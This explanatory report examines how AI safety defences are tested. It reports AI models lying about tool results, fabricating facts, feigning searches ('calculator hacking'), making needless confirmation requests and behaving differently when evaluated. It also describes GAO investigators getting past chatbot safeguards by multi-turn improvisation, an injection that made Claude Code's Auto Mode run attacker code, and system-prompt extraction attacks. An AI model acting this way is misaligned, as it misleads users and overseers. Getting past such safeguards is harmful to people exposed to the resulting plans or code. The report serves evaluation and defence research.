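Microsoft's detector did worse on second-round attacks than on first-round ones, while TaskTracker did better, although the rounds were only a few weeks apart and had the same goal. The best detector in the table was the language model for first-round attacks and TaskTracker with Phi-4 for second-round attacks. Adaptation may not explain all of the change, because the second round used only the two easier ways of delivering the email.

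Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed test suggests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

Attackers who adapt to a defence don't always succeed in the time available. In the second round of LLMail-Inject, no team beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. But that round lasted five weeks, and a live product has to resist attacks for longer.

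### Two results for Claude Code's Auto Mode

In August 2026, two tests of Auto Mode gave very different results within three weeks of each other. Anthropic commissioned the first from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. A success would have meant serious, irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or stolen data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or either of the other two Claude models tested.

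The second came from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports an attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs against Opus 5 in Auto Mode. The user asked for a summary of a website, and the attacker's code then ran on the user's computer. The sample was small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a blog post about the finding, reports that the main version succeeded in three out of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three and four out of five.

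The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so its test measured how often attacks made for one model work on newer ones. Rehberger wanted to know whether the 0.00% figure would hold against a targeted attack, so he built one for the system he was testing. He showed that a skilled person with time to experiment could find a way in that worked repeatedly.

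The commissioned test also gives little information about what Auto Mode adds. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which left Auto Mode almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, and Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying model more than the full set of safeguards in a real deployment. Rehberger, by contrast, attacked Claude Code through its ordinary tools.

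Both numbers are less precise than they look. The 720 attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate for attacks of this kind below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But if each scenario either always works or never does, the effective sample is 72, and the limit rises to about 4%. For Rehberger's main attack, three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

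The precise rate matters less for Rehberger's claim. As Kaur points out, a reproduced failure shows that a system can fail in a particular way, which no number of clean results can rule out. But neither test estimates what share of real attacks on Claude Code succeed. Rehberger's percentage leaves out whatever he tried before he found an attack that worked, and most attackers are presumably less skilled than he is.

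### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more realistic test of chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators asked two of the platforms for help with a mass-casualty attack and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards activated on all four, for instance by refusing, deleting content or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the plans with experts and through their own research and surveillance.

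*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives further details from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and started with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and succeeded on all four. A tester who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have reported that every platform passed.

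Scoring answers one at a time would also have missed most of the problem. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. ChatGPT failed GAO's assessment, which considered what the investigators had obtained from the whole conversation.

These tests show that determined people without special access could get past the safeguards, but not how often anyone does. GAO tried one scenario on each platform, intending to stop once it got a feasible plan or after 24 working hours. It did not carry out the plans and notes that the information in them wasn't new. The companies say they have changed their products since the spring.

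### What fixed attacks are still good for

A fixed attack set lets a team run exactly the same attacks twice. Software developers call this regression testing when they rerun old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. Apollo did something similar for Auto Mode by running one set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, before and after the improvements. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. With different attacks the second time, Apollo could have measured the overall improvement but not the new failures.

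Fixed attacks also make it easier to compare systems, because every system faces the same test. In Trajectory Labs' evaluation, the attacks never succeeded against Claude, but they succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent, with its automatic review switched on. That difference is real for these attacks, but it might shrink or reverse if attackers wrote new ones tuned to the newer Claude models, as they are free to do.

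For a comparison to be informative, the attacks have to work more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities, q₁ for the chance that a testing procedure produces harm from an unsafe system and q₀ for the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If the procedure produces no harm, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

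A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a procedure a good test. If an attack succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 against unsafe systems and q₀ = 0.1 against safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If q₁ stays at 0.9 but q₀ is also 0.9, a failed attempt leaves the odds unchanged. If q₀ is 0.85, even five independent failed attempts are weaker evidence of safety than one failed attempt in the first case.

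Attacks that almost never work are also poor at distinguishing between models. GPT-5 resists the attacks in the older agent benchmarks at least 99.8% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a safer model to score higher. These benchmarks could still catch an update that made GPT-5 much worse at resisting attacks.

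## Can catalogue prompts and model-written prompts stand in for real ones?

Companies rarely let outsiders test defences on their private prompts, so researchers take prompts from public catalogues, pay people to write them, or have a language model write them. System prompts are useful for judging these substitutes because researchers have tested the same defences on several kinds of system prompt, and because some system prompts from live products have become public.

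### Who fills the catalogues

Model developers publish prompt libraries to show customers what their models can do. The developers presumably pick examples that work well, so the libraries probably contain few of the muddled or contradictory instructions that build up in a product's prompt as people keep editing it.

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose with a system prompt. Volunteers extract these prompts and post them on GitHub. The best-protected prompts are probably missing, because volunteers can only post what they manage to extract. The prompts are real in that someone wrote them for a custom GPT, but the collections don't show how many users each GPT had, if any.

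Security-testing tools come with libraries of attacks. The maintainers add attacks that have worked on some model or appeared in a research paper. They aim to find weaknesses, so an attack that criminals use every day may get no more space than one that only a researcher has tried. A company that sells both the testing tool and a defence also has a commercial reason to prefer attacks that its defence can stop.

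### PromptKeeper on three sets of system prompts

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, describe a defence against system-prompt extraction. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer, then compares the average with two reference distributions prepared in advance. One comes from answers that reveal the system prompt, and the other from answers that the model gave without it. If the test indicates a leak, PromptKeeper discards the answer and has the model write a new one using a harmless dummy prompt. (Simply refusing would be risky, because an attacker could guess at the prompt's contents and treat a refusal as confirmation.)

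The researchers tested PromptKeeper on 79 real prompts from the GPT Store, 50 prompts written by GPT-3.5, and 151 from a curated list of prompts that assign the model roles such as food critic or Python interpreter. Their attack used 16 queries that try to make the model repeat, summarise or translate its instructions. The table shows how much leaked, measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share.

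| System prompts | Llama 3.1, no defence | Llama 3.1, PromptKeeper | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, PromptKeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store (79) | 31.0 | 1.2 | 30.7 | 1.4 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 (50) | 39.0 | 0.6 | 36.1 | 1.1 |
| Curated roles (151) | 19.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

A model with no system prompt to leak scores between 0.2 and 0.7, so on every set of prompts PromptKeeper stops nearly all of the measurable leakage and matches or beats the three other defences tested. Someone who had only the synthetic prompts would have picked the same defence as someone with the real ones.

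How necessary the defence seems depends on which set of prompts is used. On the curated prompts, Mistral leaks so little that a developer might reasonably decide against a defence. On the GPT Store prompts, its leakage score is eight times as high. This may be because some curated prompts tightly restrict the model's answers. The Python interpreter prompt, for example, requires the model to output only the result of the code, and a model that obeys this won't recite its instructions.

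Jiang and colleagues also tried an attack that asks only innocent questions, such as what the chatbot can help with. A second model then reconstructs the system prompt from 64 answers. Without a defence, this attack scored 12.7 on Llama with the synthetic prompts, 5.4 with the GPT Store prompts and 2.3 with the curated ones. The attack's developers had trained the second model on the same synthetic collection, which probably explains much of the difference. Familiar data also explains PIGuard's high score on BIPIA, although there it helped the defence.

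The weaker defences give less consistent results. One of them has GPT-3.5 rewrite suspicious queries before the model reads them. When Mistral was asked the innocent questions, this defence reduced the leakage score from 8.0 to 5.3 on the GPT Store prompts but raised it from 14.5 to 19.5 on the synthetic ones. The error margins are wide, so both changes could be noise, but a tester with one set of prompts would have seen only the drop or only the rise.

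### When the prompts decide which defence wins

PromptKeeper won by a wide margin. When two defences perform more similarly, the choice of test prompts can determine which one scores higher. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) tested an instruction defence, which tells the model not to reveal its prompt, and a filter, which blocks any answer containing the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it.

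The system prompts came from three public collections. One has 1,250 short synthetic prompts. Another has 283,000 longer synthetic prompts, but the tests used the first 200 rather than a random sample. The last has 254 role descriptions of a sentence or two, for characters such as "FashionistaGPT". The table shows how often the most successful of three attacks extracted the prompt. An attack succeeds if the model's output is very close in meaning to the system prompt.

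| Model and defence | Short synthetic prompts | Longer synthetic prompts | Role descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, instruction | 7.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3, filter | 1.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Falcon-3, instruction | 1.4% | 10.0% | 78.7% |
| Falcon-3, filter | 1.7% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2, instruction | 68.0% | 74.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2, filter | 5.0% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

For Llama-3, the filter is better on both synthetic collections, but the instruction is better on the role descriptions. For Falcon-3, the instruction looks excellent on the short synthetic prompts but nearly useless on the role descriptions. The conclusion is the same across the collections only where one defence is clearly inadequate, as the instruction is on Gemma-2, or where both work, as on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

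The filter probably struggles with role descriptions because they are short, and a model can reword two sentences without repeating a long piece of either. It's harder to say why Falcon-3 ignores the instruction so often on this collection. The exact figures for the instruction defence also deserve some caution. For each open model and collection, the paper reports the same success rate, to two decimal places, for all three attacks, which would be a strange coincidence.

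Even without defences, which model looks more vulnerable depends on the prompt collection. An attack that gave step-by-step instructions extracted 97% of the role descriptions from GPT-4 and 30% from GPT-4.1. The same attack extracted 46% of the longer synthetic prompts from GPT-4 and 80% from GPT-4.1. Das and colleagues conclude that short prompts are more vulnerable on every model they studied, but on GPT-4.1 all three of their attacks succeeded most often on the longer prompts.

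### System prompts in live products

The prompts in these collections don't look much like the system prompts of major products. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four other, public collections. Most are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can fully verify, but Anthropic published 31 of them itself. For five Claude models, the researchers could compare the published prompt with a leaked one.

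| System prompts | Length in words |
|---|---|
| Role descriptions used by Das and colleagues (three examples) | 30 to 40 |
| PromptKeeper's synthetic prompts (length requested) | about 150 |
| Coding agents in the leaked and published collections (average) | 3,878 |
| Chat assistants in the same collections (average) | 5,630 |
| Five Claude prompts, as published (average) | 3,080 |
| The same five Claude prompts, as leaked (average) | 20,215 |

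Role descriptions also differ from product prompts in content. They cover who the chatbot is and what it likes to talk about. In the 407 product prompts, about 58% of the words explain how to use tools and follow procedures, 5% concern safety, and only 3% describe the assistant's identity or personality. These shares are rough, because the program that sorted the text classified only 35 of 48 passages correctly in a check.

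Real prompts are also more likely to contain instructions that seem to conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found 85 that told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. The two instructions may apply in different situations, but the model has to work out which one to follow, which it rarely has to do with a synthetic prompt of a few sentences.

Using an official prompt only partly solves the problem. The five published Claude prompts devote about 35% of their words to safety and 17% to tools, compared with 9% and 57% in the leaked versions. The leaks look broadly genuine, since four of the five contain at least 76% of the published text's five-word sequences, although the fifth contains only 38%.

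Anthropic says in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it doesn't publish. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule he couldn't find in the published text, Claude attributed it to a separate set of instructions that follow the core prompt and cover features such as memory, web search and file creation. A tester who used the published prompt would therefore have Anthropic's own words, but would leave out most of what the model receives in a chat with these features on.

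The choice of test prompts can affect the results of extraction tests. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that measured leakage fell as test prompts went from synthetic personas of about 100 tokens to production prompts of 4,000 or more (a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). Some of the longer prompts also contained defences, so length may not be the only reason. The test's settings can also affect the results. Das and colleagues limited the model's answers to 512 tokens, which is enough for a role description but too short for a 3,000-word prompt.

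A short test prompt could therefore exaggerate the risk that an attacker copies a product's whole prompt. It could also hide a risk, because a real prompt may contain one valuable detail, such as a confidential rule for approving refunds, and an attacker who gets that sentence doesn't need the other 20,000 words. Leaking that one sentence would barely change a score for overall similarity.

### How a language model writes test prompts

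Researchers usually make synthetic prompts in four steps. They choose seeds, such as topics or example prompts, use a language model to generate new prompts from them, filter out those they can't use, and label the rest, for instance as harmful or harmless. Each step can make the dataset less like real traffic.

The seeds limit which topics synthetic prompts cover. PromptKeeper's synthetic prompts came from a collection that started with the names and descriptions of 26,000 real custom GPTs, so their topics are probably realistic. AdvBench's topics reflect what its creators thought of.

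Model-written prompts tend to be uniform. The instruction used to generate PromptKeeper's synthetic prompts specified about 200 tokens each and a fixed opening phrase. One of these prompts, for a chatbot that explains computer commands, reads like an advertisement. It recommends the chatbot to both beginners and advanced users but contains no rule about what the chatbot must not do. Prompts for real products contain many such rules and vary widely in length. The longest that Patsakis and colleagues mention has 34,900 words.

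For RealGuardrails, a dataset for training and testing models to obey their system prompts, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gathered real system prompts from the GPT Store and from HuggingChat, a free chatbot service. They removed prompts that were extremely long, obscene or not in English, and prompts without a clear rule that a model could follow or break. They also removed GPT Store prompts that needed uploaded files or connections to outside services. This left 1,850 prompts for training.

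These choices make sense for a dataset that other researchers need to run, but they exclude many of the complicated applications. At most 651 of the 1,850 prompts came from the GPT Store. The rest came from HuggingChat, where prompts tend to contain fewer rules. So the prompts are real, but they lean towards simple chatbots.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote about ten user messages for each system prompt, 18,497 in total. Half were meant to fit the system prompt's rules and half to conflict with them. One system prompt tells the model to play Carlos, a duck in Baltimore harbour who may only quack and describe what he does. In one message from the conflicting half, the user orders Carlos to speak English, which clearly conflicts with the rules. In another, the user asks for his opinion on how geopolitics affects urban ducks. That might lead a model to answer in English, but the user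 hasn't asked it to break a rule, so some people would put the message in the other half. When a model writes prompts to order, the labels often reflect what the researchers requested, and the prompts may not match them.

Mu and colleagues wrote the 239 cases in their own test by hand instead of relying on these messages. They based the cases on 14 system prompts that they had kept out of the training data. In one, the system prompt describes an assistant that only writes sales emails, and the user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. A real customer might make a request like this without meaning to attack the system. However, about half of the cases come from adding a list of banned words to a system prompt, and 14 applications are too few to represent all the others.

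The synthetic messages may still be good training material. The researchers trained a small Llama model on a mixture that included them, and the success rate of injections on AgentDojo's easiest tasks fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. The share of legitimate tasks the model completed rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. But RealGuardrails supplied only about an eighth of the training examples, so other data may have caused the improvement.

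### Simulated users compared with real ones

A single message is easier to imitate than a whole conversation. To produce conversations cheaply, researchers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and replies to the assistant. Simulated users tend to be cooperative and to write clear, complete messages, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase themselves confusingly and get annoyed.

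In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. One simulator was an ordinary model told to act like a user, and another was a model first trained on what real people wrote in WildChat. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose the ones they preferred.

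People showed no clear preference between the original assistant and the one trained against the role-playing model, choosing the trained one 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). They preferred the assistant trained against the WildChat-based simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points).

During training, the assistant's scores kept rising in conversations with the model playing the user, but the improvement didn't carry over to real people. A team that tested the assistant only with that model would have reported a success.

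Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing more realistic and measured the effect on WildBench, where AI judges compare answers to real users' questions. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the original 55.4% of the time. This win rate was 59.9% when each conversation started with a real user's opening message, 61.3% when the simulated users were given personality traits such as impatience, and 68.4% with the WildChat-based simulator. More than doubling the size of the role-playing model made little difference, but a larger WildChat-based simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. WildBench's questions come from the same source as WildChat, which may favour that simulator, but people in the user study also preferred the assistant trained with it.

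Realistic users helped most in creative writing and role-play. The researchers found no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the answer matters more than the conversation. A simulated user may be good enough for testing whether a filter recognises a request for malware, but much less reliable for testing how a chatbot handles an upset customer over ten messages. This is a guess by analogy, because the experiment trained helpful assistants and did not test any defences.

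### Prompts made to order

Paying people to write prompts avoids some of the patterns common in model-written ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium, did this for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, commissioning more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of harm from outside suppliers. It keeps about half of them secret so that developers can't train their models on the official test.

Buyers who commission prompts can choose the mix. MLCommons can order enough prompts about a rare harm to measure how a model handles it, whereas a random sample of chats might contain none. But the proportions then reflect what was ordered rather than what users send, so the failure rate on the test doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

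A supplier's staff also write to a specification, knowing that someone will check whether each prompt belongs in its category. This probably makes their prompts clearer and more obviously harmful than those of a user who is embarrassed, vague or trying to hide a purpose. A buyer who uses several suppliers can check whether a model's failure rate depends on which company wrote the prompts. If it does, the test is measuring the writers' style as well as the model's safety.

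### A company tests its own detector

A vendor's comparison can be careful and still favour the vendor, as with Gate, the commercial injection detector that scored an F1 of 97.4% on public datasets. Goehausen and Sousa selected the 16 datasets and tested their own product on them, but they used scores that others had already published for rival detectors instead of running the rivals again. A rival's score may therefore come from an older version of that detector or a different sample of the same dataset.

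The difference in training data is more serious. The report treats rivals' self-reported scores as upper limits because those companies may have trained on the same data. But Gate's score comes from cross-validation, so it has the same advantage.

The mix of prompts also makes the headline result look more impressive than it is. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of 84.4%. The same detector would be useless on live traffic, where attacks are rare.

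According to the results summary, Gate came first on eight datasets, second on three and third on one. The full table also shows it fourth on NotInject (false alarms on suspicious-sounding text), fifth on HarmBench (harmful requests) and seventh on BIPIA (injections hidden in documents), all of which could matter to a customer.

To their credit, Goehausen and Sousa publish that table and a long list of what the test leaves out, including very long documents, legal contracts, clinical notes and attackers who adapt to Gate. They also warn that the product they sell has had extra training on private data and may perform differently. A hospital that reads the whole report will learn that it can infer little from the 97.4% about how Gate would perform on its own records.

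Having an outside organisation run the test removes some of these problems. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, compares guardrail models on the same 7,232 prompts. The company ran the tests in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own models in the comparison, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, took its prompts from three public datasets that any developer could have trained on. Only ToxicChat contains real user traffic. It supplied 5,083 of the prompts, but each dataset counts for a third of the final score, so the 450 handwritten prompts in XSTest affect the score as much as all of ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis weighted the datasets equally to stop the largest from dominating. This is reasonable for comparing different abilities, but a company that wants to know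 how a model would handle ordinary chat should look at the ToxicChat results separately.

### When synthetic prompts are the better choice

Real prompts aren't always preferable, because some harms are so rare that a log contains too few examples to test a defence. Zhang and Ren's sample of 20,000 prompts and answers from a company's logs contained 89 cases of self-harm content. At that rate, the company would have to read about 225,000 texts to find 1,000 cases. It might never find enough requests about biological weapons, and a tester would want to know how the defence performs before the first real one arrives.

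Privacy is another reason. Real conversations contain names, medical details and business secrets, so an operator often can't give them to an outside tester, let alone publish them. Anyone can share a synthetic system prompt, which lets other researchers repeat the test and look for mistakes.

Written prompts also let a tester change one thing at a time. For example, Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes pair an attack with a harmless notice that has the same formatting, and a log would almost never contain such a pair. The same method could show whether a filter treats a question differently when a nurse asks it or when it is written in Spanish.

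These are reasons to use synthetic prompts to find and explain failures, but not to estimate how often failures happen. That holds even though synthetic prompts and WildChat conversations gave similar rankings of models in at least one audit. Models may also detect that a prompt is artificial and behave differently.

Testers can reduce the gap by making only part of the test synthetic. Suh and colleagues kept the simulated user but trained it on real messages. This is even simpler with system prompts, because an operator already has the real one. The operator can run model-written attacks against that prompt, with its own tools connected, without showing either to anyone outside the company.

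## Do real conversation logs predict behaviour better than written tests?

Logs of real conversations contain prompts in the proportions that users sent them, at least for the product and months the logs cover. But they record how people talked to an old model, and the developer wants to know about a new one. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for getting around this problem, called Deployment Simulation, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

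### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a simple procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Delete everything that came after each message. What remains is called the prefix, and it may include several earlier messages and answers.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
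4. Have a language model grade the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked for a spreadsheet formula, got a wrong one and complained. If the conversation is cut off after the complaint, the new model receives the request, the old model's mistake and the complaint, and writes a reply. The user can't respond to that reply, so the method doesn't show how a conversation with the new model would develop. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

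They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

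All 20 behaviours are rare. The most common is "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. GPT-5.4 did this in 322 of every 100,000 live answers, and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000.

At such low rates, the grader's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 for self-harm, those errors would add 10 per 100,000 to the rate, well over the 3.7 the researchers measured. The same grader scores the answers before and after release, so consistent mistakes would appear in both rates and could make a forecast look more accurate than it is.

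The method measures how often the model misbehaves, not how accurate a filter is. If a simulation finds 20 bad answers in 100,000, that result doesn't show whether a filter would have caught those 20, or how many of the other 99,980 the filter would have blocked by mistake. An operator could run a new filter over the same conversations, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, but would still have no labels showing which were attacks.

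### Predicting whether a behaviour becomes more common

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will increase. OpenAI already had a test for this called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one, the developer can expect more misbehaviour after release.

The failure rates on this test don't directly predict how often a model will fail in live use. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the challenging prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in only 0.038% of live answers, a rate about 420 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

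Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

The gap is less reliable than it looks, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where the measured failure rate was zero before and after each release. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the conversation logs score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10.

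In five of the 13 cases, Deployment Simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the cases as independent, even though the same categories recur from one release to the next. With the smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

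The comparison also doesn't involve written tests, because both sets of prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts for their difficulty, while the simulation's prompts are a random sample, so the result favours sampling real prompts at random over hand-picking them. Williams and colleagues regard Challenging Prompts as a strong stand-in for traditional tests, which is plausible, but they did not measure how well handwritten or synthetic prompts would have predicted the same changes.

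Some separate evidence suggests that written tests can give the wrong failure rate. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in agent safety tests with their behaviour in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have expected too many failures.

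### Predicting the rate itself

A forecast of the actual rate is more useful than a direction, and harder to get right. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio. If the forecast is r₁ and the live rate is r₂, the error is whichever is larger of

r₁ / r₂ and r₂ / r₁.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. An error of that size would be, for example, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 when the live rate is 15, or of 15 when the live rate is 10.

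On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecasts and live rates was 0.91 across 60 pairs. Using the old rates as forecasts could also have produced a high correlation, because some behaviours are dozens of times more common than others and mostly stay that way.

A tougher test is whether the simulation predicts rates more accurately than assuming they won't change. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 answers. The GPT-5.2 rate is also the no-change forecast.

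| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. For harassment and fabricated facts, the simulation's forecasts were less accurate than simply assuming no change.

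Overall, the simulation showed no gain. The researchers had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If K of N live answers are bad and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

and a lower score means that the live result was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better).

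Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large disadvantage on fabricated facts, and the bad forecast for calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. An operator who cares most about rare but serious behaviours might reasonably prefer a different rule.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, where the simulation's error was smaller than the no-change forecast's in eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation's error was smaller in only three. One reason is the simulation's fixed bias in some categories. If its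 estimates are always 30% too low, it will predict a fall even when nothing changes.

For the nine categories with challenging prompts, the researchers also turned those results into forecasts. They fitted a line through earlier models' failure rates on the prompts (x) and live rates (q), both as logarithms:

log q = α log x + β.

With only three earlier models per category, the line's predictions can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The live rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories, and the average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

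The team registered two sets of forecasts, which complicates that p-value. It registered the first publicly on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered the second on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The first set did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin.

The paper reports that, after seeing the results, the team found an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and another in one of GPT-5.2's live rates. Correcting them made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. At most, these results support the claim that Deployment Simulation can detect large changes that a developer would otherwise miss, while raising some false alarms about behaviours that stay the same.

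### Why the replay environment caused the largest errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

This could have happened because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the software and tools around the model worked differently in the replay than in ChatGPT.

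To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own live conversations. Write R₅.₂ for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, R₅.₄ for its simulated rate on its own conversations, and L for its live rate. Then

R₅.₂ / L = (R₅.₂ / R₅.₄) × (R₅.₄ / L).

The left-hand side is the forecast error. R₅.₂ / R₅.₄ is the part due to using old prompts, because only the prompts differ. R₅.₄ / L is the part due to the replay environment, because the model and the source of the prompts are the same. The two parts can cancel out, for example if one is 2 and the other is ½.

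The test environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. A behaviour involving a browser had the largest error, probably because even a small difference in how the browser works, or how the model learns about it, could change how often the model misuses it.

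Prompts from a few months earlier were a good substitute for current ones, but real prompts still gave a bad forecast when the setup was unrealistic. An operator that replays its own logs should first check the setup by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. If the rates don't match those in live use, the forecast for a new model isn't very reliable.

Old prompts may predict behaviour less well when a new model can do things the old one couldn't, because people will ask it for different things. Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, though OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those periods. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

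### Replaying the work of agents

The environment is a bigger problem for agents. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and what each tool returns depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. An unreleased model connected to the real systems could leak data or delete something during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool outputs. OpenAI tested this on its own employees' coding tasks by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original tool outputs, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of other tool calls, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

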